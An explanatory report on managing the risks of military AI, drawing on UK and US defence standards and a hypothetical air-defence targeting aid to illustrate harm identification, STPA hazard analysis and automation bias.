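# Managing the Risks of Military AI and of Delegating Military Work to It

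## What armed forces delegate to AI, and the basic terms of risk management

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that once needed human thought, such as sorting surveillance images, proposing targets, scheduling repairs, drafting reports and, in some cases, aiming and firing a weapon. Giving software this work is delegation, even if a person still approves the result. Risk management means working out beforehand how a system could cause harm, making that harm less likely or less serious, and then having a named official decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Engineers developed the practice for aircraft, vehicles and munitions. Armed forces now apply it to software that learns from data and whose individual outputs nobody can fully predict.

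Three official documents supply most of the vocabulary. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is the directive British defence staff must follow when they develop or use AI. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, is the American standard for finding and reducing hazards in defence systems of every kind, including software. The department's *Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)* is a voluntary guide to scoring the risks of an AI project. None of them is a finished method for today's systems. MIL-STD-882E dates from 2012, DAGR's questions are a starting point for discussion, and British officials describe JSP 936 as in many ways an "ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development when they issued it.

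### The work that armed forces hand over

The most prominent American system for intelligence and targeting is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and flags possible targets. US forces used it in the 2026 war with Iran. More than 100,000 personnel were using it by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and a month later the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands and organisations (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Pentagon's AI chief credits it with replacing "six, eight, ten" older data analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

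User counts are poor evidence about targeting because people use the same platform for many purposes. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) reviewed the systems that journalists and researchers had reported from the United States, Ukraine and Gaza. They warned that people without privileged access can hardly establish what part such software played in a particular use of force.

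The use of AI in planning is harder to document. In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence listed several planning tools among the uses its directive covers, including software that develops possible courses of action and software that divides tasks between crewed and uncrewed units. The list shows what the ministry expects its staff to build or buy, but gives little evidence of what commanders already rely on. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also reviewed mostly proposed uses when it examined decision support for commanders who run whole operations.

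The evidence for logistics and maintenance is more recent. By September 2026 Maven also supported supply, readiness and budgeting, as Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley*, an article named after the Pentagon's AI chief. In August 2026 a Pentagon standards official showed engineers how to connect a language model to the department's records of purchases and component failures, so they could query both in plain English. The official's slides, Olness (2026), *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research*, label the more ambitious examples as visions, such as an assistant that would find every recently bought microchip that failed a heat test and suggest a replacement.

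Office work has moved to AI fastest. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial language models, in December 2025. An official quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) said that by September 2026 about 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used the portal, and roughly half a million used it almost every day. The same official said about 80,000 people were using generative AI at the start of the current administration. Staff have also built some 100,000 agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. These figures are rough. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly number above Harper's total for all users to date. Both numbers can be right only if the two officials counted different groups or at different times.

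The harm an error would do varies a good deal across this office work. Officials have described using the portal to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*), and in October 2026 the department began a trial of AI for managing secret and sensitive material (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The British directive exempts common office tools only where the risk from the resulting material is low, so the same language model can fall inside or outside the rules depending on how its text is used.

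Autonomous weapon systems, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The oldest well-known examples are defensive. US warships have carried the Phalanx gun since 1980, and in its automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles with no further order. Weapons that have learned from data to recognise a target are harder to predict than Phalanx, which follows fixed rules. Armed forces disclose little about how often they let such weapons fire unsupervised. Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that the long international debate about autonomous weapons has drawn attention away from other military uses of AI that may matter more.

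### Three degrees of delegation

These uses differ in how much a person still does. At the lowest degree of delegation, the machine summarises a report or marks vehicles on an image, and a person works out what to do about them. At the next, a decision-support system analyses information and proposes an action, which a person may accept or reject. At the highest, the machine acts, and people set its goals beforehand or watch it work.

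Software that only provides information can still cause harm. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that the errors of purely digital systems may be subtler than those of robots, because a credible but false answer from a language model can lead an officer to make a poor decision. Olness gives an engineering example in which a model that reads maintenance records might attribute a part's failures to a technical standard when the real cause was in the supply chain. The ministry therefore asks project teams to identify the operator's other sources of information, which gives some idea of how much the system's advice will influence the decision.

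Human approval also varies in value, depending on how much time and information the person has and how far they have fallen into automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Many systems have several modes with different degrees of delegation, and the ministry requires a separate analysis of each mode's effects on people.

### What armed forces hope to gain

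Speed is the reason cited most often for delegating military work to AI. CSET observes that commanders must combine a lot of information quickly to make life-and-death decisions, and the UK Ministry of Defence expects decision support to make planning faster and more rigorous. The Ministry also wants machines to take over bomb disposal and reconnaissance in dangerous places so that fewer soldiers die, and it expects supplies to reach units more efficiently. Nadibaidze and colleagues add a possible humanitarian benefit for people caught up in the fighting, alongside serious risks.

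Official language about saving staff is more careful. The British ministry writes about productivity gains and says AI will augment people's roles rather than replace them, but it also tells project teams to plan for changes in the number and location of personnel. Armed forces short of recruits will presumably be interested in those changes.

JSP 936 gives no measurements of these benefits, but it does give a way to weigh them by comparing an AI system with whatever did the job before. A team may argue that the specific risk from the system is no greater than that of the people or technology it replaces. For example, route-planning software should carry no higher risk of failure than human planners did. To make this argument, the team needs a record of how well the humans performed, and many units will never have kept one.

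### The air-defence aid

A hypothetical missile battery helps explain the terms. It guards an airfield close to a civilian air corridor. Four operators, a supervisor and a commander used to run its control post. The operators watched the radar picture, where each aircraft appears as a track, a line of successive positions. They compared a track's speed, height and heading with published flight routes, checked whether the aircraft answered a coded identification signal, and called it by radio if they were still unsure. The supervisor settled doubtful cases, and the commander decided whether to fire.

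The battery now has the air-defence aid, software that labels each track friendly, civilian or hostile and advises the crew to ignore, watch or engage it. Two operators review the labels, and the other three posts no longer exist. The commander still gives every order to fire. The aid is not connected to the launcher, so it can only recommend. With it, the battery can follow many more tracks at once, respond sooner to a fast missile, and keep fewer people at a site that an enemy would like to hit.

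Air-defence crews have used computer aids for decades. Nadibaidze and colleagues explain that the older ones typically apply rules that give the same output for the same input. If a system has instead learned patterns from recorded radar tracks, its engineers may be unable to explain in human terms why it classified a particular aircraft as hostile.

### The terms

A **hazard** is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. One hazard of the aid is an airliner wrongly labelled "hostile". **Harm** is the death, injury, damage or loss that may follow, in this case the deaths of the passengers. A hazard often passes without harm, for example because the airliner is out of range or an operator spots the mistake.

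MIL-STD-882E calls a harmful event a "mishap", a term the Department of Defense uses largely for unintentional harm. Shooting down an enemy bomber is not a mishap, but shooting down an airliner mistaken for a bomber is, even though the crew fired on purpose.

**Likelihood** is the chance that the harm occurs, which is usually lower than the chance that the software makes an error. **Severity** is how bad the harm would be. **Risk** combines the two. A **safeguard** is any measure that removes a hazard or lowers the likelihood or severity of the harm; the American standard's term is "mitigation measure".

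**Residual risk** is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The UK Ministry of Defence bases its approvals on residual risk and assesses it as if the safeguards were "working as intended", which is a large assumption. Suppose the aid labels one airliner in 10,000 as hostile, the operators catch nine out of ten such errors, and the commander fires on the airliners they miss. The battery then shoots down one airliner in 100,000. If tired or trusting operators catch only half of the errors, the rate rises fivefold to one in 20,000, even though the software and the paperwork have not changed.

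The **risk owner** is the named official who accepts a residual risk and answers for that decision. For the aid, this would be whoever approved its use, probably someone well above the battery commander. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as the risk that the proper authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. Under that definition, no measurement can show that a risk is acceptable, so the proper authority has to decide.

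### The cycle

Most risk management methods have five steps: identify, assess, reduce, accept and monitor. MIL-STD-882E divides the same work into eight, with separate steps for writing down the approach, choosing safeguards and checking that they work. JSP 936 adds requirements specific to AI, while another British document, JSP 892, covers the general procedure.

To identify hazards, a team examines the hardware, the software, the points where people interact with them and the conditions of use, and consults accident records from similar systems. It then assesses each hazard by estimating the likelihood and severity of the harm it could cause.

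The American standard lists ways to reduce risk in order of preference. The first is to design the hazard out, and the second is to change the design so that harm becomes less likely or less serious. Next come engineered devices that interrupt the chain of events, then warnings, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For the aid, an engineered device might block any advice to engage until the software has checked the identification signal, and a warning might sound whenever the software has low confidence in a label. Telling operators to double-check every hostile label is a procedure, so it belongs to the last and weakest group. The Department of Defense advises against relying on that group alone where the harm could be death or permanent disability. This is a problem for anyone whose main answer to the dangers of military AI is that a person will review the output.

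Some risks are hard to reduce. DAGR also allows a decision maker to accept, transfer or avoid a risk. The UK Ministry of Defence states that staff must not adopt an AI system if the difficulty of assuring it creates too much risk.

The risk must be accepted before the system exposes anyone to the known hazards. Monitoring then continues for as long as the system is in service, because accident reports and users' experience may reveal new hazards or show that an old estimate was wrong. The revised risk must then be accepted again. British staff must also check that the system is still within its operating envelope, the conditions engineers designed and tested it for. If an enemy began to fly drones at the speed and height of light aircraft, the aid could be outside its envelope overnight without any fault in the software. The team would have to return to the first step. If the aid's behaviour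 went outside acceptable bounds, the ministry's rules would require the battery to stop using it until the responsible officials had reviewed it.

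## Listing the harms a military AI system could cause

The risk management cycle starts with a list of possible harms. A harm missing from that list tends to be missed again later, when people estimate how likely each harm is and officials decide whether to accept the risk. Engineers often build such lists by working out how each part of a system could fail. Military AI needs a wider search, because a system can hurt people even when it works exactly as its makers intended.

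### Who could come to harm, and how

Under the UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, project teams must begin by identifying everyone who interacts with a system or is affected by it, including the targets of military action. The ministry's examples of these groups include designers, operators, regulators, civilians and allied forces. Teams must then assess the effects on each group and justify any bad effects by showing that the good ones outweigh them.

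The list includes the targets, even though a weapon exists to harm them, because the law of war protects enemy fighters who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A team that leaves the enemy off its list will probably forget these fighters.

The Ministry of Defence takes its headings for kinds of harm from its policy on human security, which concerns the safety and wellbeing of people rather than of states. JSP 936 says there are seven headings but lists eight. The ministry's *Human Security in Defence* (2024) explains the mismatch. Seven headings come from a 1994 report by the UN Development Programme: personal, political, economic, community, health, food and environmental security. British defence added an eighth, information, and now counts "seven plus one".

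A planning tool that recommends destroying a road bridge could cause eight kinds of harm, even if the recommendation contains no error. Destroying the bridge could physically harm the people crossing it. Traders who can no longer reach their market suffer economic harm, and the town beyond the river may run short of food. Ambulances take longer to reach patients, which harms their health, and fuel from wrecked lorries pollutes the water. The bridge may be a medieval monument, in which case its loss is a cultural harm. The town may also lose its only source of news if the cable that carries it runs under the bridge's deck. If the tool chose the bridge by analysing residents' private messages, people may become afraid to speak freely, which is a political harm.

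The headings suit some systems badly. The ministry wrote them to help planners understand a population in a conflict, and they have no obvious place for harms such as a destroyed radar or a leaked code. JSP 936 partly makes up for this by also requiring teams to look for unwanted bias, security weaknesses and failures that could spread between connected systems.

The team must repeat the analysis for every mode and level of autonomy. The air-defence aid might, for example, have a second mode that hides friendly tracks to keep the screen clear. An enemy jet wrongly labelled "friendly" would then vanish from the screen, whereas in the normal mode an operator would still see it and might notice how it behaves. With six affected groups, eight headings and two modes, the team already has 96 combinations to consider. That is manageable but tedious, and people fill in tedious forms carelessly. The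 Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) record that the ministry's outside ethics advisers agreed that its principles must not become a "box-ticking" exercise.

### The six factors in DAGR

The Department of Defense starts more from the organisation that uses the system. For DAGR, it added operational and sustainability factors to PEST, a business checklist of political, economic, social and technological factors.

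| Factor | What it covers | An example for the air-defence aid |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Community, income, education, ethnicity, employment, public perceptions | Residents turn against the base after a near miss |
| Technological | Effects on the organisation if a system stops, works wrongly or falls to an attacker | A bad software update leaves the crew without labels |
| Operational | Losses from military operations or faulty processes; also law, ethics, reputation and the way people and machines interact | The battery uses up its missiles on decoys |
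| Political | Government policy, legislation, international relations | A neighbouring state closes its airspace to the force |
| Economic | Funding, purchasing, labour costs, skills, market conditions | The only supplier doubles its price |
| Sustainability | Climate, energy use, social responsibility, human security | Wreckage contaminates farmland |

Human security has eight headings in JSP 936 but is a single item under sustainability in DAGR. A team could file the destruction of an airliner under DAGR's operational, political or sustainability factor, but the British instruction to identify the people affected brings the passengers to mind more directly than any of these. The British headings, however, are unlikely to prompt anyone to consider a supplier's bankruptcy or a change in the law, so a careful team could use both lists.

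DAGR's factors also overlap. The Department of Defense spreads supply-chain risks across several of them, putting insecure software under technological factors and a poor contractor under economic ones. Overlap matters little when the list serves as a reminder, but it can cause double counting when a team adds up scores.

The department adds that a risk may grow or shrink during a system's life and may pass to any other system that depends on it. The team therefore has to consider harms outside its own project. If a regional headquarters also received the aid's labels, it could act on a false "hostile" and send fighters after an airliner that was never within the battery's range.

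### Intended harm, misuse and disuse

A car maker can treat every death its product causes as a bad outcome, but a missile battery is meant to destroy aircraft, so some of the destruction it causes is intended. The American term "mishap" does not cover shooting down an enemy bomber, and the UK Ministry of Defence similarly separates harmful effects from a capability's "intended military effects". The ministry still expects teams to show that the benefit of using AI outweighs any wider damage.

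Unintended harm includes side effects that people foresee. If an air-defense battery correctly identifies a bomber and shoots it down over a village, the wreckage may kill residents. The crew knew this could happen but did not want it, so those deaths belong on the list.

Separating intended effects from harms works less well when harm builds up over many attacks. If software lets a force find and strike ten times as many lawful targets, every destroyed target counts as an intended effect, but the damage to the surrounding streets may also grow tenfold. A team that examines one attack at a time will miss that increase.

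The ministry also asks teams to describe how someone might misuse a system and what would happen if nobody used it. Its detailed guidance, JSP 936 Part 2, is closed to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page in a training tool made with the ministry's research laboratory, Dstl. But another page in the tool, *The UK's AI Principles*, reproduces the five questions teams start with. They cover the system's purpose, the reasons for using AI, the people affected, the place of use and the ways the system might fail, which is where teams consider misuse and disuse.

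Misuse means using a system for a purpose or under conditions that nobody approved. An enemy's attempts to exploit the system can also count as misuse, although JSP 936 treats them as a security matter. Disuse means leaving a useful system unused, whether the force never fields it or a crew switches it off or ignores it. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020), a report on an Australian workshop, describes the dilemma that adopting AI late may put a force at a disadvantage, while adopting it prematurely may cause inadvertent harm.

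The harm of disuse depends on what would replace the system. In the earlier example, the battery shot down one airliner in 100,000 with alert operators and one in 20,000 with tired or trusting ones. Suppose the old crew, working by hand, would have shot down one in 50,000. Switching the system off would then double the danger to airliners if its operators were alert, but cut it by more than half if they were tired or trusting. Judging whether disuse does harm therefore requires evidence about both ways of working. Supporters can always imagine a battle that the system would have won, so a team should demand as much evidence for such claims as for claims about accidents.

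### A grid for the air-defence aid

The grid below lists harms that six groups could suffer from the system's use, misuse and disuse. A real team would work with the battery's crew to fill it in, and would probably find more than one entry for each box.

| Group | Use | Misuse | Disuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline passengers and crews | The aid labels an off-course airliner hostile | The force moves the aid to a busier air corridor without testing it there | Overloaded operators mistake an airliner for a bomber |
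| Own and allied aircrews | The aid labels a jet hostile because its identification equipment has failed | The crew relies on the aid beside an ally whose aircraft are missing from its data | The crew cannot keep up and closes the airspace, so a damaged jet cannot land |
| The battery's crew | An operator suffers lasting distress after a lawful attack that left seconds to think | A headquarters ranks operators by how seldom they disagree with the aid | Two operators do by hand the work of five |
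| People on the airfield | The aid labels an attack drone civilian | An enemy copies an airliner's identification signal | A missile arrives before the operators have sorted the tracks |
| People living nearby | Wreckage from a correctly identified bomber falls on homes | Police use the aid's recordings to follow private flights | A missile that the battery should have stopped hits the town |
| Enemy aircrews | The aid has no label for an aircraft that is surrendering or carrying wounded | The commander takes "hostile" to mean "lawful to attack" | Overloaded operators skip the radio call that would have revealed a surrender |

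A team using a checklist that covers only technical failures would list the three wrong labels in the "use" column. Good engineers would probably add the untested corridor, the missing allied data and the copied signal, but the other twelve boxes would stay empty.

Some of the harms missing from the list are easy to prevent if somebody notices them early. For example, the designers could add a label for protected aircraft, or the commander could require a radio call before every engagement. Others make the technical risks worse. A headquarters that rewards agreement with the aid is unfair to the crew, and it also teaches operators to agree even when the aid is wrong, which could lead to the deaths of passengers.

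A trial of the Australian method also identified risks beyond technical faults. Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022), in *Case Study*, applied its 20 topics to an imagined command system. They modelled it on a research system that let one operator manage 17 uncrewed vehicles in a 2018 exercise, work that would normally occupy about 68 people. The analysis produced seven risk scenarios. Flawed data and an attack would appear on many technical checklists, but the scenario on personnel advancement probably would not. All seven are hypothetical, so they are evidence that the method widens the search for harms, not that these harms are likely.

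### Can the list be complete?

A demand to account for all negative outcomes could mean considering every category of harm for every affected group, which a team can come close to doing. It could also mean foreseeing every sequence of events that ends in harm, which no team can do.

Narrow headings help people think of specific harms, but they leave gaps that a single heading such as "harm to anybody" would not. British defence found one gap in the UN's seven headings and added information as an eighth, and the Department of Defense found two gaps in PEST. The department warns that its own descriptions "may not address every component or concern" and makes the decision maker responsible for whatever is missing. Devitt and colleagues describe their topics as the outcome of one workshop, not an exhaustive review. Adding a heading for "other" harms and revising the list regularly would cover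 most of what is missed.

There are too many possible scenarios for any such remedy to work. Suppose ten conditions affect the aid, such as weather, traffic, jamming and the age of the radar, and each has five levels. They combine in 9,765,625 ways. A team that tested one combination a minute, day and night, would need more than 18 years, and it would still have ignored the order in which things happen. An enemy will also look for the combinations that the team skipped. AI agents are even harder to test because each action they take changes the situation they face next. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), such agents challenge assumptions such as the idea that testers can specify a system's inputs and behaviour.

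In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence asks for analysis that covers "all" the people affected and "all" modes of operation, but only "reasonable" failure modes and security threats. It concedes that nobody is likely to be able to identify every input outside a system's intended design.

Listing categories of harm can be useful even when a team can't predict the causes, because a safeguard against an outcome can work without anyone knowing what will cause it. For example, a team that lists "airliner shot down" may be able to guard against it without foreseeing that a pilot will fly around a thunderstorm while the radar is half jammed.

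### Preparing for harms that nobody foresaw

Defining a loss broadly makes such safeguards possible. "The battery destroys a civil aircraft" covers every way this could happen, including those the team never considered. STPA, a method for tracing how unsafe commands arise, also starts from such losses. The battery could then adopt a rule against firing into the civil corridor until air traffic controllers confirm that the target is not an airliner. The rule would protect the pilot avoiding the storm, whatever caused the false label. The drawback is that it would also give some protection to an enemy bomber in the corridor.

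A varied group of assessors is more likely to include someone who thinks of the storm. The ministry wants diverse teams in which people of any rank feel safe to raise problems. The Australian workshop brought together 104 people from 45 organisations, who posted short claims online and added evidence for or against them. The organisers encouraged radical and controversial ideas. In earlier uses of the online platform, people low in a hierarchy had produced more ideas than their seniors. This is weak evidence because Devitt had a declared interest as the platform's owner, but a radar operator plausibly knows things about a night shift that a colonel does not.

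British project teams may consult outsiders too late. Under the toolkit that Dstl presented in September 2024, a team first assesses its own system, then consults relevant experts and stakeholders if it has scored an ethical risk as medium or higher. A harm the team overlooks cannot raise the score, so the teams that most need outside help may never ask for it. *How do you identify ethical risk?*, from the same training tool as the five questions, recommends consulting stakeholders and experts and mentions no such threshold.

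There is also little time to list harms. Gaetjens and colleagues had three months and the equivalent of one full-time person, which they wrote limited how comprehensive their analysis could be. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) reports that the British ministry has sent software and AI purchases through a three-month fast-track process since April 2026. *The UK's AI Principles* warns that "doing something stupid faster than your opponent is not a strategic advantage," though it allows for a different approach to risk in urgent cases.

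Narrow operating envelopes reduce the number of scenarios that can occur. The ministry requires measures that limit a system's behaviour, for instance by place, time or function. If the battery used the aid only at three of the five levels of each condition, the 9.8 million combinations would fall to 59,049, which the same team could test in 41 days. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* similarly proposes a bounded "mission envelope" for agents. The ministry also tells teams that buy a civilian robot or autonomous vehicle to identify how military conditions differ from those it was designed for, including the presence of an enemy who wants it to fail. Outside a narrow envelope, however, the crew must work without the aid, and the harms in the "disuse" column return.

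Reassessment catches some of the harms that the first list missed. British teams must repeat the ethical risk assessment when material changes to a project's scope or outputs suggest that its risks have changed. The UK government's general *AI Risk Management Toolkit* explains that reassessment is needed because AI systems change during their lifetime, so there is no "final version" to check.

Deciding which changes should prompt a new assessment is hard. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) criticises Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomous weapons, for not specifying how large an update must be before a system needs revalidation. A supplier could deliver twenty small updates, none of them "substantial", that together leave the battery with a very different aid. Changes outside the software, like the enemy's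 switch to slow drones in the earlier example, are even easier to overlook. The team therefore also needs to reassess the system when there are new flight routes, new enemy aircraft or reports of near misses, and to set a fixed review date to catch changes that none of these triggers cover.

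## Tracing how a harm could arise in the chain of control

A list of harms is hard to act on until a team knows how each one could arise. The destruction of an airliner could begin with a dead sensor, a wrong label, a misheard radio call or an order given ten seconds too soon, and each needs a different safeguard. Engineers can search for causes by supposing that a part breaks and following the consequences forward, or by starting from the loss and working back through the people and machines that should have prevented it.

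### Starting from a broken part

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the team works forward from each part of the system, listing the ways it could fail and working out what would follow. For the air-defence aid, the team might list a loss of power to the unit that queries aircraft for their identification signal. No aircraft would then appear to answer, and the aid would label friendly jets hostile. A second unit would help, as would an alarm that sounds when no aircraft has answered for a minute.

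Analysts can count more than hardware faults as failures. In *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) at the US Naval Postgraduate School studied AI aids for air and missile defence. The failures they considered include crews distrusting the software, faulty or outdated training data, and an aid choosing wrongly when another AI system disagrees with it. An analyst using this approach still has to think of something that has gone wrong with a part, a person or the data.

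### Accidents in which every part works

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a Navy pilot who aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile, as the test plan required. An antenna was in the dummy missile's path, so the aircraft's software switched to a better-placed missile, which was live, and fired it. Apparently nobody involved knew the software had this feature. The pilot, the software and the missile all did what they were supposed to do, so an FMEA would have had no broken part to start from. The handbook omits references, which makes the story hard to check, but it also covers the better-known loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. The lander's leg sensors gave a false signal as the legs unfolded, the software treated the signal as a touchdown, and the engines shut down 40 metres above the surface.

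AI makes such accidents more likely. Software that learns from data normally gets some labels wrong, so a classifier can label an airliner hostile without having broken. A spare copy would not help, since it would give the same wrong label. In a team of people and machines, the danger may lie in what the people expect of the machines and what the machines are designed to expect of the people. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists mismatched timing, wrong assumptions and poor coordination between people and automation among the causes of accidents in which nothing fails.

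Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find these causes. Its premise is that people and machines keep a system safe by giving the right commands, and that they need enough feedback to choose those commands.

Researchers disagree about how much more STPA finds than older methods. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison it found all the causes the older methods did and many others, but they are promoting their own method. *A system safety approach* (2019) also reports that STPA found more scenarios than FMEA for a radiotherapy machine. But Sulaman compared the two on the same collision-avoidance system and found similar results. A team that has the resources for both should probably use FMEA for the cables and power supplies and STPA for the decisions.

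### Losses and hazards at the battery

An STPA begins with the losses that people with a stake in the system refuse to accept. For the battery, these include the deaths of people aboard a civilian or friendly aircraft, and death or destruction at the airfield in an enemy attack. The analyst then names the hazards that could lead to these losses. In the first hazard, "wrong target", the battery fires at a civilian or friendly aircraft. In the second, "missed attack", an attacker comes within striking distance and the battery does not fire in time.

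Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a component in a hazard, because analysts then overlook other causes. Wrongly labelling an airliner "hostile" is a hazard if the system under study is the aid alone. For the whole battery, the hazard is "wrong target" and the mislabelling is one of several causes, since a commander without a computer could make the same mistake.

Each hazard can be restated as a rule that the design must enforce, such as "the battery must not fire at civilian or friendly aircraft". Another rule should cover what happens if the battery fires at one anyway. For example, McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, requires a way to end an engagement after the missile has launched.

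### Who commands whom

The analyst next draws the control structure, a diagram in which commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. The table below gives the battery's structure in words. For now, the assumption is that the two operators review the aid's labels by making the same checks as the old crew did.

| Controller | Commands or advice | Feedback received |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Tells the battery when it may fire; supplies flight routes and identification codes | Reports after each engagement |
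| Commander | Orders the launcher to fire, hold fire or destroy a missile in flight | Operators' reports, current labels, launcher status |
| Operators | Correct labels; confirm targets to the commander | Radar picture, identification replies, flight routes, pilots' answers by radio, the aid's labels |
| The aid | Advises the operators to ignore, watch or engage | Radar tracks, identification replies, flight routes |

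The aid's advice does not fit neatly into the category of commands because the aid has no authority over the operators. But an alarm can influence people who are free to ignore it, and *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which applied STPA to several AI systems, counted a false alarm to a doctor as an unsafe command. Leveson and Thomas write that confusing commands with feedback seldom changes the results much, because later steps examine both.

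Sometimes a flaw is visible in the drawing alone. Here, headquarters receives reports of engagements but not of the labels that operators had to correct, so it cannot tell whether the aid is getting worse.

### Finding the unsafe commands

For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous:

- not to give it;
- to give it at all;
- to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- to stop it too soon or continue it too long.

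The US Missile Defense Agency used this approach to assess its missile defence system. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) explains it with a fictional interceptor, whose "fire enable" command prepares a launch station to accept a target. The hazard is an accidental launch. Omitting the command could not cause one, and sending it late would only delay a launch. Sending it wrongly or too early, or sending "fire enable" and "fire disable" in the wrong order, could leave the station ready to fire when nobody intended it. The command could not be stopped too soon, because it is a single message.

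Omission was harmless only because that analysis concerned accidental launches. A battery that guards an airfield can also cause deaths by not firing. Its unsafe commands include at least these eight:

| Command or advice | Unsafe form | Situation | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid advises "engage" | Wrongly given | The track is an airliner | Wrong target |
| The aid advises "engage" | Not given | An attack drone is flying like a light aircraft | Missed attack |
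| The aid advises "engage" | Too late | A fast missile is seconds away | Missed attack |
| The aid advises "watch" | Stopped too soon | An aircraft that looked civilian turns towards the airfield | Missed attack |
| Operators correct a label | Not given | The aid has labelled a friendly jet hostile | Wrong target |
| The commander orders "fire" | Wrong order | The operators are still calling the pilot | Wrong target |
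| The commander orders "hold fire" | Continued too long | The friendly jet it protected has landed and an attack has begun | Missed attack |
| The commander orders a missile to self-destruct | Too late | The operators have just recognised the target as an airliner | Wrong target |

Leveson and Thomas call the four forms "provably complete", but that claim doesn't extend to the situations, which the analyst has to think of.

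The table should include wrong advice about an airliner, even though two operators and a commander stand between the aid and the launcher, because Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to assume the worst case, in which existing safeguards may not work. The British rule for residual risk assumes that existing safeguards do work.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) suggests that errors of timing and duration may be particularly hard to overcome because AI and its human controllers can work at very different speeds. If the aid updates its labels every second and a radio call takes twenty seconds, a label could change many times before the pilot answers.

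### Two complete scenarios

The last step is to explain how each unsafe command could arise and how a sound command could fail to have its intended effect. A controller might break down, follow a bad rule, obey a bad order or act on a false picture of the situation. If the picture is false, the analyst traces where the feedback went wrong. For human operators, *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* adds mistaken ideas of how the system behaves and errors in written procedures.

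Pereira and colleagues give two scenarios for their fictional interceptor, and neither involves a broken component. In one, operators switch off every setting that makes old tracks expire. An accidental "weapons free" command then prepares the launch station to fire though there is no threat in the sky. In the other, the crew is testing the system with a simulator when the launch station connects to live interceptors. For a moment, before the fire control software is notified of the change, it could send a test command to a real weapon.

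The air-defence aid could similarly advise the crew to engage an airliner, even if everyone followed procedure and all the equipment worked as specified. Suppose an enemy jet crosses the civilian corridor. The operators query it, get no reply and confirm the aid's "hostile" label. The jet then passes close to an airliner. The radar software matches each new echo to the nearest predicted track, and because the aircraft are so close, it swaps their tracks. The aid keeps the old labels for thirty seconds, because its designers wanted to stop them from flickering. The airliner now carries a "hostile" label that the operators have already confirmed, and the commander fires.

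As a safeguard, the software could cancel labels and confirmations whenever two tracks come close together, and withhold any advice to engage until the operators have checked again. STPA can also cover deliberate attacks, so the analyst should ask how an enemy might exploit the same weakness. A pilot who knew about the swap could fly close to airliners on purpose, and the safeguard would protect the attacker until the operators finished the new check.

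In another scenario, an operator's correct command does not last. The aid labels an off-course airliner "hostile". An operator reaches the pilot by radio, changes the label to "civilian" and moves on to the next track. A second later, the aid recalculates every label from its own data, which do not include the radio call, and changes the airliner's back to "hostile". The commander knows that the operator has just dealt with the track, assumes the operator chose the label and orders the launcher to fire. To prevent this, the designers could make a correction last until a person removes it, and show the commander who set each label.

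The safeguards for the two scenarios conflict. If only a person can remove a correction, an enemy jet that swaps tracks with the corrected airliner gets a "civilian" label that the software cannot cancel. The designers would have to decide which safeguard takes priority, then re-examine the commands for the new design.

### When the crew stops identifying aircraft

Now suppose that the battery drops the operators' own checks, so they no longer query aircraft, look up flight routes or call pilots, and only accept or reject the label on the screen. The commands in the control structure stay the same, but most of the operators' feedback disappears. They can still see the radar picture, but it comes from the same radar as the aid's data. They no longer get the pilot's answer, which was the one piece of evidence that was never in the aid's data. If an airliner's identification equipment fails,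 the operators have no information beyond the aid's data that could show it is civilian.

In the earlier example, the operators caught nine out of ten wrong labels. If they can no longer catch any, the battery shoots down one airliner in 10,000 instead of one in 100,000, even though the software and the two people on duty are the same.

The battery also loses its record of the aid's mistakes. When operators made their own checks, the battery could count how often they disagreed with the aid. Without those checks, they have little basis for disagreeing, so the count falls towards zero. Headquarters could easily take this as proof that the aid has improved and cut the crew again.

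A crew can lose its independent evidence about a target even when no AI is involved. McCarthy analysed how a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, and the crew had only one working way to identify friendly aircraft. The jet never answered the identification signal, probably because of a power fault on board.

One remedy would be for operators to identify one track in twenty themselves before the aid shows its label. This sample would take a long time to reveal an error as rare as one in 10,000 but would soon show a sharp rise in errors. Experiments would have to establish how carefully operators check the other nineteen tracks.

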